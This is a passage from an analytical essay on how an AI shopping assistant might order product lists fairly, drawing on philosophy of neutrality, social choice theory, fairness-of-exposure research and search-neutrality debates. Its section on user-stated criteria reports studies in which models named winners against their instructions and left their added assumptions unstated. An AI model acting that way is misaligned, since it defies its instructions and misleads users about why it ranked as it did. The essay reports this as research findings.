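The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch replied in 2010 that Carolyn must choose some layout but doesn't have to use it to steer anyone. Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes their essay at length. They accept that shaping choices must be permissible where nobody can avoid it, and that the location of the dishes would have affected some students anyway. But they insist that intention matters, because "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". Persuading people with facts and valid arguments leaves the judgment to them, they argue, while exploiting their inattention replaces their judgment with someone else's.

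An assistant's list can both inform and steer. A buyer who takes A's first place as advice gains evidence to weigh against everything else they know, but a tired buyer who stops reading after A is only steered. Hausman and Welch's objection seems weaker against the assistant than against Carolyn, because the buyer asked for a good laptop, while the students never asked Carolyn what to eat.

Ivanković and Moles (2025), in *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, argue that the answer depends on what the person in charge knows. They agree with critics that paternalism is avoidable, and that it is trivial to say every environment influences people. But if Carolyn, a cafeteria manager, can predict the effects of every layout, including the current one, she controls the outcome whatever she does. In their example, the cafeteria sacks Carolyn after a protest,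 and staff who don't know how layouts affect customers happen to recreate hers. James, an equally expert manager, then arrives and leaves it unchanged. Ivanković and Moles hold that customers have no more and no less reason to complain about James than about Carolyn.

Engineers at an AI company could easily find themselves in James's position. If A leads most lists because the engine usually places A's review first in the context, that is an accident until the engineers notice. After that, leaving the order alone is a decision, and the company is responsible for it. The engineers can no longer defend the order by saying they didn't touch anything, but the argument doesn't settle which order they should choose.

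Ivanković and Moles also think that reliable prediction reduces the moral difference between intending an effect and foreseeing it, but they don't say by how much. Intention matters for at least one practical reason, because a company that puts A first to please A's maker will probably keep doing so after A gets worse, while a company that puts A first by accident has no motive to keep it there.

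Some philosophers defend deliberate steering. Pedersen's *In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* (2022) argues that people who will contribute to others' choices anyway may consider what they are contributing to. Hausman himself now supports displaying healthier food more prominently because he thinks it does little harm and probably helps many people.

Carolyn could also avoid steering by choosing at random. Ivanković and Moles concede that this sometimes works, but object that nobody knows how to randomize a park or a doctor's way of presenting a diagnosis. Software can easily shuffle a list, so that objection doesn't apply here. Their other objection does. A random layout may be harmful, so the manager has to rule some layouts out, and it is hard to see why she shouldn't also rule out the useless ones. If laptop E's battery tended to catch fire, nobody would want E on top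 in a fifth of all lists. An assistant that removes E for safety has already started judging the laptops, and it needs a reason to keep one that is merely bad. Random ordering is easiest to defend among laptops that the assistant has no good reason to rank above one another.

### Neutral in aim, treatment or effect

Political philosophers have long argued about whether a state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life, and critics such as Joseph Raz and George Sher doubt that it should be. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), distinguishes the state's intentions, the policy it adopts and the policy's effects. A demand for neutrality can apply to any of the three. For a list, neutrality of aim means not intending to favour any option, neutrality of treatment means applying the same rule to every option, and neutrality of effect means that the order leaves no option better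 or worse off.

No single list can be neutral in effect if position influences readers. If an assistant listed five equally attractive laptops and position made no difference, 20 of every 100 buyers would choose each. With the position bias from the books experiment, the top laptop gains about seven buyers and each of the others loses about two. If the assistant rotates the laptops so that each comes first in a fifth of the lists, each averages 20 again. The ordering can therefore be neutral in effect across many lists, although the one list each buyer sees still influences them.

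Patten objects to neutrality of effect because almost every policy fails it, including ones that hardly anyone finds unfair. For example, freedom of choice makes boring and unpopular ways of living harder to sustain. Likewise, if an assistant honestly says that laptop E is slow, fewer people will buy it. The assistant couldn't say so if it had to give every laptop an equal chance of being bought.

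Neutrality of treatment is much easier to achieve, but it depends on the criteria. Suppose A's 80 points are the average of 90 for its screen and 70 for its battery, and B's 79 the average of 72 and 86. If the screen has weight *w* and the battery 1 − *w*, the scores are

A = 70 + 20*w*

B = 86 − 14*w*

A leads when *w* is above about 47%, and B leads when it is below. Both versions of the rule treat every laptop alike, but the choice between them determines whether A or B leads.

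Equal treatment can also have unequal effects. In one of Patten's examples, a town opens a field to every team sport. Softball players benefit at once, while the few cricket lovers still can't find enough people for a game. Similarly, a rule that ranks laptops by average rating and ignores any with fewer than 50 reviews would leave out a good new model from an unknown maker.

Neutrality of aim places the fewest demands on the outcome. Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured the first hotel in its input by about 26 percentage points, though presumably nobody at Google intended this. Patten gives the example of a state that establishes the majority religion purely to strengthen its own authority. The legislators' intentions count as neutral because they have no view on whether the religion is true, but the policy is plainly not neutral.

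An auction for first place would pass the tests of aim and treatment, because the platform has no preference between A and B and the same rule applies to every bidder. Patten counts markets as neutral in treatment because their rules favor nobody's tastes, but he assumes that people start with fair shares of money, which isn't true of a small workshop bidding against a large manufacturer. Buyers have the strongest complaint about the auction, because they may find E on top, and neutrality between sellers doesn't help them.

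Patten defends neutrality as a "downstream" value, meaning that people can have non-neutral reasons for being neutral. His reason is that the state should give its citizens a fair opportunity to live by their own values, which doesn't extend to ways of life that deny others the same opportunity. A company that ranks laptops doesn't tax or coerce anyone, so it needs a different reason, perhaps fairness to sellers or the trust of buyers. Either reason would support treating A and B even-handedly but wouldn't protect a deodorant that doesn't exist.

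### Swapping the names

Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has a precise test for one kind of neutrality: relabelling the options should only relabel the result. The mathematician Kenneth May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, used it to characterise majority voting between two options. As Hansen (2009), in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, sets it out, each voter *i* has a value *D*ᵢ of 1 for preferring *x*, −1 for preferring *y* and 0 for indifference. A rule *f* turns these values into a group decision on the same scale. It passes the test if

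*f*(−*D*₁, …, −*D*ₙ) = −*f*(*D*₁, …, *D*ₙ)

so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too. Majority rule passes, but when the two sides are equal it returns 0, a tie. A written list has no such way out.

Suppose two laptops, X and Y, have the same price and reviews, and the assistant can tell them apart only by name. If a deterministic rule, meaning one without randomness, puts X first, it must still put X first after the names are swapped, because it receives the same input: one laptop called X and one called Y, with the same details. But the laptop now called X used to be called Y, so under the test Y should come first. The same contradiction arises if the rule starts by putting Y first, so no deterministic rule can pass the test and still put one of the two on top.

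A lottery can order two options, X and Y, neutrally. If it puts X first with probability *p*, it puts Y first with probability 1 − *p*. Swapping the names must leave both chances unchanged, so *p* = 1 − *p*, and the only neutral lottery is a fair coin, with *p* = 1/2. *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences* (2020) describes the same dilemma in an election for one seat. If every voter approves of the same two candidates, a rule either returns both as winners or favours one of them.

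Identical products are rare, but evenly balanced disagreement causes the same problem. Suppose three reviewers rank laptops A, B and C as ABC, BCA and CAB, so that each laptop takes each place once. Relabeling A as B, B as C and C as A produces the same three rankings, but from different reviewers. A rule that treats reviewers alike and laptops alike therefore has no basis for picking a winner. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (2026) traces the general result to Hervé Moulin's work in 1983. With *n* voters and *m* options, a fair rule that always names one winner exists if *n* and *m*! have no common factor. Seven reviewers and five laptops meet this condition because 7 doesn't divide 5! = 120, but three reviewers and three laptops fail it because 3 divides 3! = 6.

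With three tied laptops, the test requires all six orders to be equally likely. Rotating through ABC, BCA and CAB isn't quite enough. Every laptop gets every place equally often, but A is above B in two of the three lists. Drawing the starting order at random, as California does for its ballots, removes this advantage.

Alphabetical order is neutral in aim and treatment, but it fails the relabelling test because the maker of B could move its laptop to the top just by renaming it "Aardvark". Unless names change, the same makers benefit on every list in every product category, so their advantages add up instead of averaging out. Sorting tied laptops by database number or date of entry has the same flaw.

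The formal test can't determine what counts as a label, so someone still has to decide. If a brand name tells buyers nothing about quality, swapping it shouldn't change the order. But if one brand's laptops break down less often, its name is evidence of quality, and a rule may reasonably use it.

Deciding to use a lottery also doesn't determine what should take part in it. *Algorithmic neutrality* (Phillips-Brown, 2023) gives the example of a news outlet choosing at random which of two Democrats and four Republicans to interview. If it draws among the six candidates, the interview is twice as likely to go to the Republican Party as to the Democratic Party. If it first draws between the parties, each Democrat has twice the chance of each Republican. Similarly, if one company makes laptops A and B and another makes C, a draw among laptops puts the first company's products first two-thirds of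 the time, while a draw among makers does so half the time. Under a draw among laptops, the company could also raise its chance of being listed first by releasing a nearly identical third model.

### The dispute over search neutrality

Most of the arguments about neutral lists come from a dispute about Google. Phillips-Brown recounts that Adam and Shivaun Raff founded Foundem, a price-comparison site, in 2005. In June 2006 Google changed its algorithm, and Foundem dropped from the top three results to positions in the 70s, while Yahoo and Microsoft still ranked it highly. The Raffs then began a campaign for "search neutrality", which would bar search engines from having any editorial policy except ranking by relevance.

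The law professor James Grimmelmann's chapter *Some Skepticism About Search Neutrality* (2010) identified eight meanings of "search neutrality" among its advocates and concluded that none would lead to sensible regulation. His summary of the chapter, published under the same title (2011), gives some of his reasons. A search engine that treated all websites equally would be useless, because people use search engines to separate good sites from bad ones. A duty to rank by relevance is too vague for a regulator to enforce. Requiring Google to use a uniform and fully transparent algorithm would help spammers.

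Grimmelmann later considered a narrower idea in *Some Thoughts on Antitrust, Neutrality, and Universal Search* (2012). He argues that nobody can accuse Google of manipulating its results without a baseline to compare them with, so he treats neutrality as even-handed procedure, which he calls impartiality. A strong form would require engineers to change the algorithm without knowing which sites would gain or lose. He rejects this because they couldn't have stopped DecorMyEyes, a glasses seller that provoked furious reviews to raise its rank. A weaker form would forbid only changes that favour Google over its competitors, but many of these changes, like showing a map directly in the results, also help users.

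Phillips-Brown offers the best reply, although he too thinks that neutral search is impossible. Relevance has several dimensions, and relevance alone often doesn't determine how to weigh them, though the searcher's purpose sometimes does. A buyer who edits photos has in effect chosen a high *w*, so A should come first. Someone who is just looking around hasn't chosen a weighting, so the engine has to rely on some other value to set one.

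Yet some comparisons have the same result under every weighting. If E has a worse screen and a worse battery than A, no value of *w* puts E ahead. Phillips-Brown says a search engine "fails on its own terms" when its ranking deviates from the relevance it promises, and is biased when it does so systematically. A critic can therefore show that a list is biased without knowing the correct order. This answers much of Grimmelmann's worry about the baseline, at least when the differences are clear.

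It doesn't help with A and B, where either order is defensible and a company could hide much favouritism. A lottery would provide a baseline for detecting it. If the assistant claims to shuffle A, B and C fairly, B should lead about 33 of every 100 lists, with a standard deviation of 4.7. If B led 50, chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

### Can an assistant come close to neutrality?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that AI developers should approximate neutrality even though they can't reach it. Their subject is politics, where a moderate position is still a position and silence tends to help the stronger side. They add that a model's randomness can make it neutral on average but biased in a particular answer, which is also true of a fair lottery. Following Raz, they argue that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and they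 propose eight techniques for getting closer to it.

Three of these apply fairly well to shopping. The assistant could refuse to rank the laptops. Fisher and colleagues rate refusal as safe, clear and fair, but unhelpful. It might not even be fair, since buyers without advice may fall back on the brand they know. The assistant could also present several reasonable views, such as one list for screens and another for batteries. That gives buyers more information, but one list still has to come first. Or it could be open about its bias, for instance by telling buyers that A, B and C are too close to rank and that their order is random. In Fong and colleagues' experiment, people who knew the order was random still favoured the top because looking further took effort, so such a notice would probably remove only part of the advantage.

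The approach is sensible, but "closer to neutrality" can mean different things. Shuffling all five laptops equalises their exposure but makes the order less relevant, while sorting strictly by relevance does the reverse. Fisher and colleagues' ratings don't establish how much of one is worth giving up for the other, and a company has to decide that before it can rank the rules by how close they are to neutral.

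### Should the assistant order by worth?

Perfectionists in political philosophy hold that the state may promote ways of life it judges valuable. A perfectionist about lists would say that the assistant should put the best laptop first without worrying about neutrality, because a ranking by quality is the help the buyer asked for. In *Speech Engines*, Grimmelmann supports a similar view of search engines, which he sees as advisors that help users reach their own goals. On this view, a good advisor would not occasionally recommend E just to be fair to its maker.

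This is convincing as long as "best" means best for what the buyer wants. It is more controversial if the assistant also decides what the buyer ought to want. Suppose a student asks for a cheap gaming laptop, and the assistant puts an easily repaired model first because it considers waste a serious problem. Patten's idea of self-determination explains the objection: people have an interest in pursuing the values they hold, even when other values might be better. Hausman and Welch would add that the student loses some control over the decision if the assistant uses position to influence it without giving a reason. If the assistant says that the first laptop is slower but will last longer, the student can disagree.

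A perfectionist can reply that the student may have no settled view for the assistant to override. If people make up many of their preferences on the spot, as Hausman argues, the list will help form them whatever its order, so it may as well do so in a good direction. He relies on rules of thumb that hold for most people, such as that healthier food is usually the better choice. Another might be that a longer-lasting laptop is usually the better buy. But a cafeteria manager who gets such a rule wrong affects only one cafeteria. An assistant with a billion users could push the same mistaken idea of a good laptop on buyers everywhere, and makers who disagreed would soon have few customers.

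Quality is also little help to the perfectionist at the top of this list, where a second tester might reverse A and B. The perfectionist can still argue that A should always come first because it is slightly more likely to be the better laptop. Always putting A first gains the average buyer about a point compared with shuffling the top three, but it gives A's maker every first place based on a difference that may not exist.

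## Which ordering rules come closest to neutrality, and what does each cost?

The one-point gain from always listing A first assumes that every buyer takes the first laptop. In practice some choose lower ones, so a comparison of rules needs figures for every place. Suppose that 50% of buyers choose whichever laptop comes first, 20% the second, 15% the third, 10% the fourth and 5% the fifth. These shares are invented, and they assume that buyers respond only to position. Under a strict quality order, the average buyer then gets

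0.5 × 80 + 0.2 × 79 + 0.15 × 78 + 0.1 × 70 + 0.05 × 60 = 77.5

| Rule | A | B | C | D | E | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort by quality | 50% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 77.5 |
| Shuffle only A, B and C | 28% | 28% | 28% | 10% | 5% | 77.15 |
| Shuffle all five | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 73.4 |
| Cheapest first | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% | 50% | 67.6 |

Sorting by quality gives A two and a half times as many buyers as B, though A scores only one point higher. Shuffling the top three removes the gap in buyers and lowers the quality of the average buyer's purchase by 0.35 points, which is less than two careful testers might disagree by. A full shuffle lowers it by 4.1 points, mostly because D and E are often listed first.

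The ordering rule matters less when position bias is weaker. If 27% of buyers took the first laptop and the rest split evenly, as in the books experiment, sorting by quality would give an average of 74.0, only 0.6 points better than a full shuffle.

Besides average quality, a rule can be judged by which sense of neutrality it meets, how easily sellers can game it and whether buyers can check it. The last row of the table assumes that better laptops cost more, so sorting by lowest price reverses the quality order. This sharply lowers average quality, but the rule treats every laptop alike and anyone can check it by reading the prices. A maker can climb the list by cutting its price, which helps buyers, or by selling the charger separately, which doesn't. Alphabetical order is just as easy to check, but it is usually unrelated to quality.

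### Exposure in proportion to merit

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, object that sorting can turn a small difference in merit into a large difference in exposure. In their example, a job site ranks three men whom 80%, 79% and 78% of employers would find relevant, and three women with 77%, 76% and 75%. If attention to place *j* falls as 1/log(1 + *j*), the men get about 64% of the exposure and the women 36%. Each woman therefore gets 45% less than each man on average, although the average gap in relevance is three percentage points. (The paper gives 30%, which seems to be the gap between the two groups' shares.)

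They define the exposure of item *i* as

Exposure(*i*) = Σ *P*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

where *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that the rule puts item *i* in place *j*, *v*ⱼ is the attention that place receives, and the sum runs over all places. When the assistant shuffles A, B and C, each has a one-third chance of each of the top three places, so its exposure is (50 + 20 + 15)/3, or about 28%.

Singh and Joachims let a platform choose its definition of fairness. It could equalise the average exposure of two groups, or make either exposure or clicks proportional to merit. Their method then finds the lottery over lists that serves users best within that limit. Equalising the exposure of men and women in a version of the job example lowered a standard measure of ranking quality by only 0.4%. The drop would be far larger if one group were much less relevant.

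For single laptops, proportionality to merit means exposure divided by merit is the same for each laptop. The five scores add up to 367, so A should get 80/367, or 21.8%, of the exposure and E should get 16.3%. With the invented choice shares, the average quality is 74.2, hardly better than a full shuffle. E has three-quarters of A's points, so it gets three-quarters of A's exposure, although almost nobody would recommend E.

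The result also depends on where the scale starts. If merit means points above 50, A gets 25.6% and E 8.5%, and the average rises to 75.9. The rule suits Singh and Joachims' example better, because a relevance of zero means no employer wants the applicant. A quality score out of 100 has no natural zero, so whoever sets the scale decides how much the better laptops gain.

One advantage of the rule is that sellers gain little from an extra point, which would raise B's share only from 21.5% to 21.7%. But the company also has to know how much attention each position gets, and *Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) cites evidence that visually striking items draw more attention than their position predicts. A laptop labelled "Best overall" could therefore get much more than its intended share.

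Guaranteeing exposure to sellers can harm users more in a list than in a single recommendation. *Equity by Design?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that such guarantees could leave users no worse off when each user gets one recommendation, and contrasts it with tests in which the harm grew as users got more recommendations.

### Ranking by the chance of being best

Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021), in *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, trace the unfairness to what the ranker doesn't know. If two products have ten reviews each and average 3.9 and 3.8 stars, the first is probably better, but not by enough evidence to justify always listing it first. Their principle is that if A is at least as good as B with probability ρ, a fair rule treats A at least as well as B with at least that probability. For a whole list, they call a rule φ-fair if, for every item *x* and every *k*,

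P(the rule puts *x* in the top *k*) ≥ φ · P(*x* belongs in the top *k*)

φ ranges from 0 (no fairness constraint) to 1 (full fairness). One way to reach full fairness is to draw a quality value for each item from the range the evidence allows, then sort the items by those values.

Suppose the errors in the laptop scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of five points. A then has a 41% chance of being the best of the five, B 32%, C 25% and D nearly 2%, and each is listed first with that probability. With the invented choice shares, about 31% of buyers choose A, 28% B, 25% C, 12% D and 5% E. The average quality is 77.0, half a point lower than under the strict sort.

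The sort has a φ of 0 because B never comes first. The shuffle of A, B and C also has a φ of 0, because it never gives D the 2% of first places that D's chances warrant. That score seems too low for a rule that is nearly fair. A company could also toss a coin to choose between the sort and the fair draw, which guarantees a φ of at least one half and loses a quarter of a point.

This approach uses only the order of the laptops' merits, so it avoids the problem of where the scale starts but ignores how much worse a bad laptop is. A laptop with a 60% chance of being the best on the list and a 40% chance of having a ruinous fault would come first 60% of the time. In reply to a similar objection, Singh and colleagues say the ranker should define merit more carefully. That is reasonable, but somebody then has to decide how much a possible fault counts.

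The rule helps newcomers. Suppose laptop F has few reviews and an estimated quality of 75, with a standard deviation of ten points. It would rank above A in about a third of lists. The maker of E could exploit this by relaunching its laptop under a new name, which would shed the bad reviews and restore the uncertainty. But under this rule the company that runs the assistant also loses more by not knowing F's quality, so it has more reason to test F. Singh and colleagues show this effect in one example and leave open whether it holds generally.

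In their simulations with film ratings, full fairness usually lowered a standard ranking score by less than one percentage point, and by 2% at most. They also ran a live trial at a computer science conference in 2020, where 213 people got papers sorted by estimated relevance and 248 got the fair draw. The fair draw roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest band of exposure. Both groups looked at about 10.8 pages of recommendations, but people with the fair lists read 28% fewer abstracts on average and bookmarked nearly twice as many papers. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the trial can't rule out either no harm to readers or moderate harm.

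### Fair across many lists, tilted in each

All these lotteries are fair only on average. Singh and colleagues point out that a coin toss between two equal candidates is fair before the coin lands but not afterwards, since one of them gets nothing. Repeated tosses even this out, which is good enough for the maker of B, because B appears in thousands of lists. A buyer sees only one list, so nothing evens out for them.

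The survey *Multi-Objective Recommendation in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) describes separate measures for a single list and for the long run. The single-list measure is based on the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone has an equal share and rises with inequality. With the invented choice shares, the index is 0.4 for any single list, however the assistant orders it. Over many lists, it stays at 0.4 under the strict sort but falls to 0.26 if the assistant shuffles the top three and to 0 if it shuffles all five.

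A lottery is also hard for a single buyer to check, because it takes many lists to show whether the odds were right. Singh and Joachims recommend tying the draw to the user's identity, so that a person who repeats a question gets the same list. This is convenient, but it means that repeating a question can't test the odds, and a tester would need many accounts.

Sellers may care about when orders arrive as well as how many they get on average. *Intertemporal Demand Allocation for Inventory Control in Online Marketplaces* (2026) counts a platform as neutral only if comparable sellers have the same average share of demand and can forecast their next orders equally well. A seller whose orders arrive in unpredictable bursts needs more stock than one who gets the same number of orders at a steady rate.

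### Fair exposure in language models' answers

Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, applied these ideas to systems that retrieve documents for a language model. In their example, a user asks about running shoes and four companies' documents are equally relevant, but only two fit in the model's context. A fixed ranking sends the model the same two every time. Kim and Diaz replaced the fixed ranking with a lottery that favored documents with higher retrieval scores, and they could adjust how strongly it favored them.

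They tested twelve combinations of retriever and model on seven tasks, with five documents in the context. Mild randomness did at least as well as the fixed ranking in all twelve combinations on a news-writing task and in eight of twelve on a task about academic papers, although most of the differences were not statistically significant. Nearly uniform randomness made the output significantly worse in 21 of the 24 cases across these two tasks. This matches the laptop calculation, where a little shuffling does little harm but a full shuffle does considerable harm. However, the models were Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, far weaker than today's assistants, and none of the tasks involved recommending a product.

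Fairer retrieval usually led the model to use its sources more evenly, except when it relied on a few especially useful documents. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) extends the method to gender and reports that gender balance in the generated text closely followed that in the retrieved documents.

For shopping lists, the main gap in this research is that it doesn't measure the order in which the answer lists products. Kim and Diaz treat every document in the context as equally exposed because the model reads them all. Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, make the same assumption. An assistant that always retrieved reviews of products A, B and C and always listed A first would therefore get a perfect score on their measures.

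Leaving exposure alone isn't neutral either. Alipour, Kargar and Zihayat (2026), in *When Attention Becomes Exposure in Generative Search*, audited answers about 44 blockchain businesses and found that the engines cited already popular voices more. The comparison can't rule out that popular writers are also better informed. *MaxShapley* (2025) instead calculates how much each source contributed to an answer, so that the engine can pay for that contribution. That could suit a reviewer who loses visitors when an assistant summarises a battery test, but it does little for the maker of B, which needs the sale.

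### What if the user sets the criteria?

Ranking by the user's stated criteria seems to avoid most of these problems, because the user decides what counts and the assistant only applies it. This works if the criteria determine the order. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a test for whether they do. For two options, the test computes the weighted total of their differences on each criterion, using every set of weights that fits what the user said. If the total always favours the same option, the criteria determine which ranks higher. Otherwise, anyone who names a winner has added something the user did not specify.

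Suppose, as before, that A scores 90 for its screen and 70 for its battery, while B scores 72 and 86. If the screen has weight *w*, A's lead is

18*w* − 16(1 − *w*) = 34*w* − 16

| What the buyer says | Possible *w* | A's lead | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The screen matters more" | 50% to 100% | 1 to 18 | A |
| "The battery matters more" | 0% to 50% | −16 to 1 | Not settled |
| "I want a good screen and battery" | 0% to 100% | −16 to 18 | Not settled |

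In the middle row, a buyer who cares only a little more about the battery should still get A, because A is slightly ahead when both features count equally. Most assistants would presumably recommend B.

Pan and colleagues tested such cases by giving OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol pairs of short answers to simple tasks, such as unit conversions. The model was given five criteria for judging the answers but not told how to weigh them against each other. In 400 trials where each answer was better on some criterion, it named a winner 176 times (44%), and in 119 of those it never stated the extra assumption it needed to choose. When instructed to withhold a verdict in such conflicts, it never named a winner. The model could evidently recognise an unsettled case, but without that instruction it often picked a winner anyway.

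Six smaller models named winners in 9% to 81% of conflicts even though their instructions forbade it. Whenever one of them named the same winner after the researchers swapped the order of the two options, that winner was better on more criteria. A shopping assistant that chose this way would favour a laptop with three trivial advantages over one with a single important advantage, and sellers could respond by adding trivial features.

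Buyers also leave out whole criteria. In three studies in *Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008), people facing decisions that mattered to them failed to list nearly half of the objectives they later recognised as relevant. They rated the missing ones almost as important as those they had listed. Someone who asks for a light laptop with a good screen may care just as much about the keyboard but not think of it. The assistant can then either ignore the keyboard or guess how much it matters to the buyer.

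Even when a buyer gives complete criteria, someone must still judge how well each laptop meets them. Pan and colleagues studied people who had compared AI answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and picked an overall winner. The researchers applied the rule that an answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 cases when it used that person's own scores, and in 28.8% when it used the average scores of three other people. An assistant that judges "good screen" from reviewers' averages is also relying on other people's scores, so it could apply a buyer's criteria perfectly and still put first a laptop the buyer wouldn't choose.

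The rule is still useful where one option is clearly better. In another set of 30,425 comparisons, where people scored each side on four criteria, the same rule settled 78% and contradicted under 1% of people's overall choices. For close pairs, though, an assistant ranking by the user's criteria often ends up relying on its own judgment, and the user may not notice if the answer opens by repeating their words.

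### How different assistants weigh the same facts

An assistant that openly uses its overall judgment can in principle match the strict sort's 77.5, since it can consider everything a buyer might care about. How close it gets depends on how much weight it gives each factor. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, a higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points in 14 of 17 models, and the models reacted far more strongly to ratings, prices and nudges than people did. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) finds that brand names change the order of ChatGPT's rankings in line with the model's associations with those brands.

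*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) had models choose between sellers of the same product on Amazon. The models differed considerably in what they emphasised, but all put more weight on rating and price than Amazon's Buy Box does, which heavily favours products that Amazon sells or ships. A model's judgment may therefore serve buyers better than a platform's fixed rule, even if nobody can state the model's rule exactly.

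The reasons an assistant gives don't reveal its weights. The models in the hotel audit almost never mentioned position, and *Understanding Mobile App Recommendation Dynamics in General-Purpose LLMs* (2025) found that the criteria models report include vague ones, such as "User Interface and Experience". Outsiders can estimate the weights from choices instead. *PriceBench* (2026) has models book hotels and fits the chance of choosing option A over option B as

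Pr(A) = σ(*c* + *f*(*p*A) − *f*(*p*B) + (**x**A − **x**B) · γ)

where σ turns a score into a probability, *f* is the effect of price, **x** lists the other features and γ their weights. The researchers show each pair in both orders, so a habit of picking the first option ends up in *c* and leaves the weights alone. Published weights of this kind would tell buyers roughly how much an assistant will let them pay for a better rating, though a buyer would have to trust the tester and hope the model hadn't changed since.

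### Asking first

The one-point gap between A and B is an average, and individual buyers may differ widely from it. If half of buyers give the screen a weight of 80% and the other half 20%, A scores 86 and B 74.8 for the first half, while A scores 74 and B 83.2 for the second. If everyone takes the first laptop listed, always putting A first gives an average of 80, and a coin toss gives 79.5. Asking each buyer whether the screen or the battery matters more, and ordering accordingly, gives 84.6, so one good question can help buyers much more than the choice between sorting and shuffling.

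Asking the shopper a question takes time. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a benchmark for shopping assistants, tells the model that every question uses up some of the shopper's patience and that a refused purchase uses up twice as much. By that measure, a question is worth asking only if the answer could change the list. "Screen or battery?" is worth asking about A and B but not about A and E. *RPCBench* (2026) goes further and counts a request for one personal pick as faulty if nothing is known about the preference it depends on, so an assistant that simply answers such a request has missed the problem.

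The kind of question matters too. In a user study for *When and How to Ask* (2026), people mostly preferred questions about features early in a conversation, but no single way of asking worked throughout. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) finds that models can generally uncover unstated preferences by talking to a user, though success varies widely between tasks. *Improving the generation of decision objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) found that people listed more objectives when they saw category names, or when someone challenged them to do better and warned that they had missed important ones. An assistant could offer categories by asking whether price, weight, screen, battery or keyboard matters most, and it should shuffle those options too.

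Asking a buyer a few questions may not help an assistant rank many more options. Pan and colleagues used up to four of each person's earlier choices to narrow down that person's weights. This settled only 2.3% more of the later comparisons, and about 15% of the newly settled ones went against the person's actual choice. *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that agents should help people form preferences as well as elicit existing ones. That fits these results, since many buyers have no fixed weights to report. But an assistant that helps buyers decide what they want also has more opportunity to steer them.

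### Groups with no overall first

The assistant could instead drop the single ranking and list the cheapest laptop, the lightest, the one with the longest battery life and the one with the best screen. Each label is a narrow claim, and buyers can check the price and the weight. Buyers can also choose which quality matters most to them without the assistant having to ask.

Suppose E is the cheapest, D the lightest, B has the longest battery life and A the best screen. C then disappears from the list, although it scores 78 and D only 70, because it is good at everything but doesn't lead in any category. Buyers who choose a heading at random would get an average of 72.25, which is worse than a full shuffle, so groups help only people who know what they want. One heading still comes first, and somebody has to choose which features get a heading, such as "lightest" but not "best keyboard". Makers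 would also compete to be best on a single feature, perhaps by removing a few grams of battery to make their product the lightest.

### The rules side by side

The losses below are measured against the strict sort's 77.5 in the laptop example.

| Rule | Neutral in | Buyer's loss | Easiest way to game it | Can the buyer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's stated criteria | Treatment, if they settle the order | Small if complete | Tune the named features | Partly |
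| Assistant's judgment | Aim, at most | None if it judges well | Tune any text it reads | Hardly |
| Price sort | Treatment | 9.9 | Move costs into extras | Yes |
| Name sort | Treatment | About 4.1 | Rename the product | Yes |
| Full shuffle | Effect, across lists | 4.1 | List more models | Only with many lists |
| Shuffle of near-equals | Effect within the group, across lists | 0.35 | Get into the group | Only with many lists |
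| Exposure in proportion to merit | Treatment | 3.3 | Raise the score, for little gain | No |
| Chance of being best | Treatment | 0.5 | Relaunch as a new product | No |
| Asking first | Depends on the rule that follows | Some time, often repaid | Depends on the rule that follows | Partly |
| Groups | Treatment, given the headings | Loses good all-rounders | Win one narrow feature | Yes, if measurable |

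No rule does well in every column, but several can be combined. The assistant can ask a question when the answer would change the top of the list, rank one laptop above another when it wins under every weighting the buyer's answer allows, and shuffle those that remain too close to call. It should also tell the buyer which laptops it shuffled. This combination uses the assistant's judgment mostly where the evidence is strong, and the average buyer loses little by it.

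Shuffling close options still requires someone to decide what counts as close. If laptops within three points of the best are tied, C joins the draw and gets 28% of buyers. If the limit is 1.5 points, the draw covers only A and B, and C gets 15%. The average buyer gains 0.2 points from the tighter limit, while C's maker loses nearly half its sales. Ranking by the chance of being best avoids this sharp cutoff, and the average buyer's laptop scores only about 0.15 points lower than when three are shuffled. But the company then has to estimate how uncertain each score is, and outsiders would find those estimates even harder to check than the limit.

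## What do law and company policy demand of rankings?

Companies can mostly choose among these ordering rules. The laws on rankings limit only what may influence the order, and few of them clearly apply to a chatbot's list of laptops. A British rule for Google, which expressly covers AI answers, comes closest.

### The UK's fair ranking rule

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, can impose special requirements on firms with entrenched market power. The CMA (2025) designated Google as such a firm in general search after finding that more than 90% of UK searches take place on Google. On June 17, 2026, it imposed the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement, which Google must comply with by December 17.

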